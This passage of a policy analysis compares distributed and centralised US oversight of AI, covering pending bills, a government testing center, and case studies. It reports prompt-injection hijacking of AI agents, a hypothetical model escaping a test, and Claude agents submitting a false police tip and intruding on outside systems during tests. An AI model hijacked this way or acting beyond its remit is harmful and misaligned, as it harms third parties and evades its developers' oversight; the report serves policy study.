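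Some of the results survived, including the testing center, which stayed open under a new name, and the requirement for agencies to have chief AI officers, which the Trump administration kept. The trial suggests that a president can get existing agencies to produce a lot of work quickly, but that outsiders need to check the work and any part that depends on the order can end in a day.

#### The United Kingdom

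Britain has tried overseeing AI through existing regulators for longer. In March 2023 its government announced five principles, including safety, fairness and a way for people to challenge decisions. It asked regulators to apply them within their own fields but gave them no new legal duty to do so. A central team would watch for gaps in oversight.

In February 2024 the UK government asked leading regulators to publish their plans by the end of April, and most did. It also offered £10 million to improve their skills, which a House of Commons committee called clearly insufficient. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, that the approach might leave gaps in the oversight of advanced AI.

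Some cooperation between British regulators worked. The regulators for competition, privacy, communications and finance already met in a joint forum, and in 2024 they opened a trial service where a company could ask one question and get an answer from all four. Financial authorities also issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cybersecurity in 2026, which Schwab and colleagues count as enforceable guidance.

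The gap for model developers remains. Schwab and colleagues found 44 relevant British provisions by July 2026. The 12 binding ones were in two laws, on online safety and on crime, and none put a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has strong technical skills, but it tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but two years later no such law was in force.

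The British experience suggests that coordination alone will not give regulators power over developers. It does not prove that spreading oversight across regulators causes this gap, because Parliament could give an existing regulator that power.

### What twenty jurisdictions chose

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the broadest recent count of who oversees AI. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", their term for influential economies without a frontier developer, such as Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The European Union counts as one of them. The study does not cover the United States or China.

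Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to July 30, 2026, and found 101 relevant documents. They recorded each body that a document named as having a role, then coded the body's type, whether it existed before it began working on AI, and its formal powers.

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Ministries and departments | 53 |
| Sector regulators | 33 |
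| Advisory bodies | 21 |
| Data protection authorities | 15 |
| Dedicated AI regulators | 9 |
| Standards bodies | 2 |
| Others | 11 |
| Total | 144 |

Only nine of the 144 bodies, about 6%, were dedicated AI regulators, and five of those were testing institutes with no enforcement powers, including Britain's. Only four bodies created specifically for AI had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill.

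The low share of dedicated regulators does not show that these governments found distributed oversight to work better. The share is low partly because of arithmetic. If each of the twenty jurisdictions had exactly one dedicated regulator and the total stayed at 144 bodies, the share would still be only 14%. The count also gives a small advisory panel the same weight as a powerful regulator and omits active bodies that no document names.

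The study examined legal texts and did not measure whether the bodies had enough staff, used their powers or prevented any harm. Governments may also start with existing agencies because it is cheaper and avoids a fight over a new law, whether or not it is effective. The study is good evidence that distributed oversight is the usual starting point and that it seldom reaches model developers.

### Tools for connecting regulators

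Lawyers and officials have several ways to make separate regulators act more like one, and older technologies provide a record of how they fail.

A lead-agency rule assigns responsibility for each kind of product in advance. In 1986, for example, the White House divided genetically modified products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department. Such a rule can still leave some products without a regulator. In 2003 the FDA declined to regulate a genetically modified aquarium fish that glowed, because people would not eat it and the agency saw no clear risk, and no other federal agency regulated it either. An AI law should therefore name a default regulator for models that fit no category.

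Agencies can also sign an agreement dividing the work between them, which is quick but depends on their leaders' goodwill. In January 2021 the Agriculture Department agreed with the Department of Health and Human Services to take over most oversight of genetically modified farm animals from the FDA. The FDA is part of the health department, but its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, refused to sign and publicly rejected the deal, and the FDA kept the work.

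Joint rules prevent contradictions because every agency adopts the same text, but any one agency can delay the rest. In 2010 Congress told six financial regulators to write quality standards for the computer models that estimate home values for mortgage lenders. They finished in 2024, and a developer could release dozens of AI models in that time. Congress could reduce the delay by letting one agency issue the rule alone if the group misses its deadline.

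Sharing technical staff is the most direct way to address thinly spread expertise. A common team could test a language model once and give the results to the FDA, NHTSA and the bank regulators. But the agencies would compete for its time, and all of them would lose its help at once if it closed. Agencies lost a shared team this way in March 2025, when the General Services Administration abolished 18F, a unit of fewer than 100 technologists who built and repaired software for other agencies. Each regulator would still need a few specialists of its own to ask the shared team the right questions and to keep working without it.

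## Overseeing AI through a central body

The center in the Commerce Department is the closest thing the government has to a shared team of AI testers. Most proposals for a central AI body would either enlarge this center or put a regulator in the same department. Its record is therefore the best available evidence of what such a body can do with little money and no legal power over companies.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

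The Biden administration set up the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Its staff were to work out how to test advanced models, write guidelines for developers and run tests. They could not require anyone to provide a model. By the end of 2024, they had worked with British government testers to test one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, under the voluntary agreements of that August.

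The center survived the change of president under a new name. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the 2025 switch to CAISI as a rebranding by the Commerce Department. The center's work also changed. The department wanted it to pay more attention to national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to how foreign models compare with American ones. The third name, CAISSI, followed Trump's September 2026 order on terminology.

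#### What it achieved

In January 2025 the center published a study of agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. The strongest attack already in use fooled one agent 11% of the time. New attacks that the center developed with British testers fooled the same agent 81% of the time, so testing with the older attack had understated the risk.

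Later that year the center's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws let an outsider take control of the agent's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The center also tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The testers did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download its models.

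These are good results for a small office, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that a government tester can get a dangerous flaw fixed without legal power. But OpenAI had its own reasons to want that flaw fixed, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do if a test result threatened the launch of its most important product.

#### What went wrong in 2026

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the $15 million Trahan's office had cited. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also gives $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British counterpart's budget.

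In April the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and other staff have left.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its model reviews. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI's support is only weak evidence that the center was doing well, since a developer might prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator that can fine it.

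In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials in reporting that the center had an informal reporting line to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. While the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings from before and after the change, so it is hard to know who is right.

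All of this was possible partly because the center has no statute of its own. No law requires it to have a permanent director or to publish its results.

### The proposals in Congress

In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues from both parties published a framework with four possible homes for AI oversight: a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. The group chose Commerce in the bill it introduced that December, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to check the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before release. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

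In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed putting AI oversight in the Energy Department. Their bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to open a testing program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

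The main proposals of 2026 again placed AI oversight in the Commerce Department. The most recent are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, proposed in November, which includes an Office of AI Security, and two bills from early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count these as the three serious frontier AI bills. All three would create a new regulator in Commerce, have it set up an evaluation system for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

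The two December bills are the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs summarizes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that they released a full draft on December 2.

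| Proposal | Home | Strongest power over developers | Effect on state AI laws | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Bars release of a model whose developer has not taken part in testing | Leaves them in place | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Existing center in Commerce | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws aimed at AI model development for three years | June 2026 draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
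| H.R. 9363 | Existing center, within NIST | None new, but it gives the center a legal basis | Leaves them in place | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | New under secretary in Commerce | Temporary orders to suspend or restrict a model | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Pending in committee in September 2026 |
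| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Office of AI Security in Commerce | Can block dangerous models | Lets stronger laws stand | Published, least prescriptive of the three latest bills |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Emergency authority to stop dangerous models | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Draft published on December 2, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Lets stronger laws stand | Introduced in early December 2026 |

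None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent agency instead. It would not share the Commerce Department's duty to promote American products. But since the Supreme Court's June ruling, its leaders would probably have no more protection from the president than a Commerce official has.

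#### State law

The proposals changed most on state law. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development. Charlie Bullock of LawAI (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought this provision made it worse than no law. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting objections and narrowed the provision for the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

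Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case, because a developer releases the same model in every state and conflicting requirements could be expensive. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, wanted uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork" (quoted by Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A state law is also a backup if the federal office loses its leaders or its budget, as the Commerce center did.

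#### Money, leaders and deadlines

The June draft would have provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on the number of specially hired technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure.

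If a testing center spent half its budget on staff who each cost $250,000 a year, it could employ 20 people on a budget of $10 million, 40 on $20 million and 200 on $100 million.

The commerce secretary would choose both the center's director in the June draft and the under secretary in the July bill. H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) has the easiest deadline, because the center it gives the secretary 60 days to set up already exists. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July bill, objects that the bill sets 180-day deadlines for an under secretary whose post it creates in a single line of the definitions.

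#### Rival approaches

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models. The department already handles emergencies, but it would depend on other agencies to tell it which models were dangerous.

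Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If that is right, a weak central law could do more harm than no central law.

The administration has gone further than its voluntary accord suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also think the MONITOR Act would effectively formalize the administration's current approach to new models. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), that approach is still voluntary on paper and gives the government access to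 certain models 30 days before release.

### One incident report under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers at a very large AI company discover that a model escaped from a closed test over the weekend, reached the internet and copied files from another company's server. Nobody was hurt. The steps below follow the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as a bill with full legal wording. The November revision may change some details.

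#### Who must file

The company first has to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". The bill lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and certain cases where the model deceives its developer. A few stolen files fall far below the bill's threshold for catastrophe, so whether the company has to report would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill's definitions don't explain.

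A company that wanted to avoid filing could argue that it never lost control because it could switch the model off. This may be why Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. Kelley (2026) reported on that effort in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Subramanyam was also pressing for a committee vote in September.

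If the incident counts, the company must report it to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, which in this case means by nine on Thursday morning. Every developer of a frontier model has this duty, whatever its revenue. If someone had been at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have had to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

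The report must give the date, explain why the incident was critical, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The bill does not require an account of the cause or a plan for repairs, although the under secretary could ask for more by rule.

#### Who reads it

The under secretary must review every report from a developer. Members of the public, including employees, can also file reports confidentially, but the under secretary may choose whether to review those. State attorneys general who sign up receive copies.

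Access is otherwise limited to personnel with a specific need to know. This limit protects trade secrets and details hackers could use, but it could also keep the report from a regulator with a related problem. For example, the FDA would want to know about the escape if the same model ran inside a medical app. The bill should treat federal regulators of products built on a model as having a need to know.

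Starting in January 2028, the under secretary would send Congress a yearly summary of incidents that leaves out company names. For example, a reader could learn that six models had escaped, but not that four came from the same company.

#### What the auditor does

The bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organization. In practice, this private auditor would read the logs and question the engineers. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill does not list either power for the under secretary.

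The auditor would judge whether the company's safety plan was good enough, point out what had failed and recommend fixes. At least every six months, it would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

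An auditor that approved a bad safety plan could lose its license unless it showed that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the company had failed to make it. This would give auditors a reason to put problems in writing. But PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, reports that auditors would have broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and that their assessments would be exempt from public records requests.

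#### How a correction happens

Suppose the auditor recommends cutting the test computers off from the internet and the company refuses. There are two ways to force the change.

The ordinary remedy is a lawsuit. A large developer must follow its own published safety plan. If the plan promised sealed test computers and the company didn't use them, the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A state attorney general who had signed up for reports could do the same, unless the federal government was already suing over the same violation. If the plan didn't promise them, there might be nothing to enforce until the under secretary tightened the minimum requirements.

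The penalty would matter most to the smaller companies in the top tier. A developer with revenue of just over $5 billion in three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so $1 million would be about a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would be about 2%.

The other way is an emergency order from the commerce secretary, which carries penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for willful violations. The theft of the files would not justify such an order unless the escape showed that the model could cause far greater harm.

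The company would therefore have to report promptly, and an auditor would examine the failure. Whether anyone could order the repair would depend mainly on how the company had worded its own safety plan.

### The case for a central body

One argument for a central body is that it would keep scarce specialists together. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, counts roughly five frontier labs (*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If each lab released four models a year and the government spent 30 days testing each model, it would be testing between one and two models at a time on average. A center with 20 testers could assign about 12 people to each.

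The average is misleading because companies often launch models close together to compete. If four models arrived in one month, the center would have only five testers for each. But a single team could at least concentrate on the most dangerous model.

The institute also suggests that, with so few labs to examine, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private auditors. That is a good argument against relying on auditors alone, though the Commerce center would need far more than $10 million a year to replace them.

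A second argument is that someone needs legal power over the companies that train general-purpose models. If Congress gave that power to an existing regulator instead of creating a new one, that regulator would have to hire model testers and write rules for developers. It would then become the central AI body while keeping its older duties.

The third argument for a central body is that it can connect incident reports from different sectors. If a model breaks into a bank, a hospital and a power company in one weekend, the incidents may fall to three regulators, each of which sees only one intrusion. An office that receives all the reports can notice that the same model was responsible. It also needs to share what it learns, and the July bill leaves too much doubt about whether it would.

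### Objections and replies

#### One office can fail all at once

When the Commerce center stopped publishing, no other federal office released comparable tests of frontier models. A central body with legal powers could fail in the same way, with worse results.

Supporters can reply that a central body need not replace existing regulators. The FDA would still review insulin apps, and under the latest bills states could still enforce their own laws. For frontier models, however, the July bill would make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from contradictory orders, but if the secretary refused to act, no other agency could step in on those grounds. Congress could keep a single decision-maker and still let the auditor or another agency appeal a refusal to the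 president, with a copy to Congress.

#### It would start slowly

A new office would probably need more than a year to issue the rules that the July bill would require within 180 days. Models could change a great deal in that time, and developers might delay safety work until they knew what the rules required.

Using the existing center would avoid part of the delay. Congress could first pass H.R. 9363 and increase the center's funding, so that it has a legal basis and can hire testers while lawmakers debate regulation. But lawmakers might then treat the problem as solved, even though a center with no power over developers would still depend on their cooperation.

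#### The White House could control it more easily

A president could hide a bad test result more easily if one office did all the testing. If several agencies tested models, the president would have to give several orders, and more people might object or tell a reporter. The center's experience in 2026 supports this concern about a central body, though the center was easier to control than a statutory body would be.

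Sector regulators also answer to the president, more than ever since the June ruling on removals. Spreading testers across them would slow political control but not prevent it. A legal duty to publish would help more, because officials who wanted to stop publication would have to break the law openly or persuade Congress to change it.

#### It could block too much

A central regulator could become too cautious, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. The concern is greatest with a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, under which a model stays off the market until officials approve it.

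The FRONTIER Act includes several precautions against this. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Auditors have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, and emergency orders expire. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. That last precaution may go too far, because if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the bill's threshold, the under secretary could not bring it under the law without a new act of Congress.

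Deadlines are the usual protection against a slow regulator, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require the center to test each model but let the developer release it if the center did not finish in time. It points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the center's capacity. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the center can finish testing 12. A licensing law would delay the other eight, while the deadline rule would let developers release them without a completed test. Congress could reduce both problems by letting the center extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, when early results gave a specific reason for concern.

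## Comparing the two arrangements on actual cases

Existing regulators and a central body would each handle some AI problems better than the other. Three cases from 2026 show where they differ: a diagnostic system that Microsoft could sell to hospitals, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to a police website, and weaknesses that AI models found in the internet's cryptography.

Congress could also combine the two arrangements. A central body would test frontier developers' models and receive their incident reports, and could order them to fix a fault. Sector regulators would decide whether a product built on a model is safe for patients, drivers or borrowers. The leading bills would in effect create this mix, because they leave medical devices with the FDA and cars with NHTSA. A purely central body, which would take over AI products too, is mainly useful as a comparison.

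The table shows how the cases stand under the present, mostly distributed arrangement.

| | Microsoft's system, if hospitals buy it | The false tip | The cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has authority | The FDA, if the system counts as a medical device | Nobody clearly does | The NSA for national security systems and Homeland Security for civilian agencies, but nobody for most private websites |
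| Who has expertise | The FDA on medicine, less so on language models | Anthropic, which holds the logs | The NSA, NIST and the two companies |
| Whom the company must tell | The FDA, about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| What falls between agencies | Changes to the underlying model | Finding the incident and linking it to similar ones | Agreeing on one public warning |

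### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

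The FDA's authority would depend on how Microsoft sold the system. Microsoft would find it harder to claim the exception for software whose reasoning doctors can check if the system ordered tests on its own, or if it gave an answer in an emergency room where nobody had time to check it.

If the system did need FDA review, the agency's doctors would know what to ask about the study. Simulated cases may not show how well the system performs when a patient forgets a symptom, and a hospital would want to compare it with specialists as well as generalists. After the sale, faults would be hard to spot because a missed diagnosis looks like a doctor's mistake. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused, but they can do so only if someone suspects the software.

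The FDA is weaker at overseeing the underlying model. An earlier version of MAI-DxO, from 2025, could run on models from several developers, including OpenAI. If a supplier changed its model, the diagnoses could change without any change to Microsoft's own software.

A purely central body would understand the model better, but it would have to hire its own clinicians, and the delay could lead to missed diagnoses. If the emergency results held for real patients, the system would get 3,300 more diagnoses right than the physicians in every 10,000 cases. That potential gain is a reason not to add a second approval without a clear benefit.

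In a mixed arrangement, the FDA would still decide whether hospitals could buy the system. A developer would have to tell the central body before changing a model that a medical device relied on. The central body would then warn the FDA, which could have Microsoft rerun a fixed set of cases. This is only a modest improvement, because the FDA could get much of the same protection by requiring Microsoft to stay on one version of the model until it had tested the next.

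### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled out the form as if it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

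*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on October 8, according to Landymore. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

No agency clearly had the power to act. The form was open to the public, so the model did not break in. False reporting is normally a crime only when a person knowingly gives the police false information, and the FTC mainly protects consumers. California's law on AI incidents covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The company accord, which Anthropic's chief executive signed the day after the company found the tip, does not provide for telling the people affected.

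The Super Intelligence Force responded by telling companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately, and called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). But *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force has no penalty of its own and relies on current law. The most promising law may be the FTC's, because a company that publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one might have deceived its customers.

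A central body could connect this incident with others. Cross also reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice websites failed to load. Neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police had reason to know about the other's problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped its cases into four categories and described their real-world impact as minimal. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it did not publish the organizations' names, partly at their request. A central body with access to the logs could check that account, which outsiders cannot easily do without the names.

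Faster reporting alone would have helped little. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have cut the other nine days to three, for a total of 75. The July version of the bill might not have applied, because the incident may not have been a "loss of control" and the model might fall below the bill's computing-power threshold, since Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest.

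The more useful power would be to make developers search their own logs and let outsiders check the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organizations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic noticed them in August only while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

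All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. No sector regulator supervises a company that builds tests for AI developers. A central body could ask which other developers used the same partner and warn them.

The mixed arrangement would leave most of this case to the central body. The police would keep their spam filter and get a notice directly from the developer, so they would not have to wait for a federal office to pass it on.

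### The weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

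Here the existing agencies had the right experts. The NSA has some of the world's best cryptographers, and NIST had already published replacement standards that the weaknesses do not affect. A new AI office would need years to match their expertise, if it ever did.

The agencies did worse at explaining the danger. In a notice on December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, since a weakness may be serious without being easy to exploit this year. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the messages confused even cybersecurity experts and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Two days before the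 NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced an unrelated and impractical attack on the newer standards, which made the week's events harder to follow.

By Saturday the companies and the administration were issuing coordinated statements, including one from Clayton. A coordinating office can therefore fix this kind of problem without a merger, if someone has the job of approving public warnings before they go out.

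Relying on voluntary notice is a bigger weakness. The June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development* describes its work as finding software flaws and distributing patches, but a patch cannot repair the mathematics of an algorithm. The government's early access under the order covers new models, not discoveries that companies make with them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not clearly have required a report either, because nobody had stolen a model, lost control of one or suffered harm. Both companies came forward anyway, but another developer might not.

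In a mixed arrangement, the law would require developers to report such discoveries to the central body, which would have to bring in the NSA and NIST within a day. Bank and health regulators would then press the companies they supervise to change their systems. The central body should also have a say in when to tell the public, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and may want to keep a weakness secret longer than a bank would. The drawback is that one more office would know the secret.

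### A break-even calculation

These cases favor keeping the existing regulators, but a new body that replaced them might still do better in the long run. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose 100 serious AI problems arise each year and existing regulators catch 40 of them, meaning they find the problems and get them fixed. The new body catches 20 a year while it is starting up and 70 a year afterward.

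| Total caught after | Existing regulators | New body, weak for three years | New body, weak for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 years | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 years | 320 | 410 | 310 |
| 10 years | 400 | 550 | 450 |

With a three-year weak period, the new body falls 60 behind. It then gains 30 a year, so it needs two more years and draws level after five. If the weak period lasts five years, it falls 100 behind and needs another three years and four months, for a total of about eight years and four months. In general:

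Break-even time = length of the weak period × (mature rate − weak rate) ÷ (mature rate − existing rate)

#### If existing regulators keep working

In this example, the new body falls behind only because the old regulators shut down on the first day. If they keep working until it is ready, the result depends on whether the old regulators and the new body find the same problems.

| During a three-year start-up | Caught each year | When the new arrangement moves ahead |
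|---|---|---|
| The new body replaces the existing regulators | 20 | After five years |
| Both work, but the new body finds only what the others also find | 40 | After three years |
| Both work and find problems independently | 52 | At once |
| The new body hires away their experts, so they fall to 30, and it finds nothing extra | 30 | After four years |

The figure of 52 comes from the 60 problems that existing regulators miss, of which the new body catches a fifth, or 12.

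An average of 40% can also combine very different rates. Suppose half of the 100 problems are in products, like a faulty diagnosis, and existing regulators catch 70% of those. The other half arise at developers, like the false tip, and existing regulators catch 10%, for a total of 40 a year. If a new body takes over only the developer problems and catches just 20% of them in its first year, the total rises to 45. The strongest argument for the mix is that even a weak new office can improve on almost no oversight.

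But running both costs more. If Congress spent the extra money on the existing regulators and they caught 50 a year, a replacement body would need seven and a half years to catch up instead of five.

#### Which numbers are guesses

History is most useful for estimating how long a new agency stays weak. The consumer bureau took 30 months to perform reliably and the intelligence director's office took at least five years, so three to five years is plausible for an AI body.

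The cases provide less evidence of how far performance would fall. If it fell by 13%, as the Coast Guard's hours on four older missions did, the catch rate would drop from 40% to about 35%, and the new body would break even after three and a half years. But an office with few inherited staff could do much worse.

The catch rates are guesses, because nobody can count the problems that everyone missed. Anthropic's log searches illustrate one way to estimate such a rate. The first scan found three of the four intrusions the company now knows about, or 75%, but four cases from a single company are far too few to apply to a regulator. A better method would be to plant known faults in test models and count how many each agency finds. Congress could order such a trial before deciding whether to replace anybody.

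### What would reverse the ranking

Small changes to the assumptions can move the break-even date by decades. Each row below changes the original example, in which the new body replaces the existing regulators and is weak for three years.

| Change | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| Problems double in number every year | About 3 years and 7 months |
| The new body never catches more than 50% | 9 years |
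| A hostile administration cuts the new body to 10% and existing regulators to 30% in years four to seven | 11 years and 8 months |
| Companies fix only 60% of the problems that the new body finds | 45 years |

Rapid AI progress could favor either arrangement. If it mainly multiplies problems, the new body catches up sooner, because most of them arrive after it has matured. But progress could also make the new body's methods obsolete and hold its catch rate at 50%. If the worst dangers come in the next three years, the existing regulators are the better choice, because they would catch 120 problems in that time while the new body would catch 60. The calculation also counts every problem equally, although one disaster while the new body is starting up could outweigh hundreds of false tips.

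A weak statute does the most damage. In the last row, the new body eventually finds 70 problems a year but has no power to order corrections, so companies fix only 42, just above the 40 that existing regulators get fixed. At that rate, the new body takes 42 years to make up for its poor start. If companies fixed only half of the problems it found, it would never catch up.

In the hostile administration example, the share of problems caught falls further for the central body than for the sector regulators, because one office is easier to silence than several. The reverse could happen if Congress protects the central body's reports by law and leaves the sector regulators exposed. Having both would limit the damage. If the central body caught 10% of problems and the sector regulators caught 30%, together they would still catch 37%, assuming they worked independently. That assumption is generous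 when both answer to the same president, and having both would not help with a case like the false tip, which no sector regulator was watching for.
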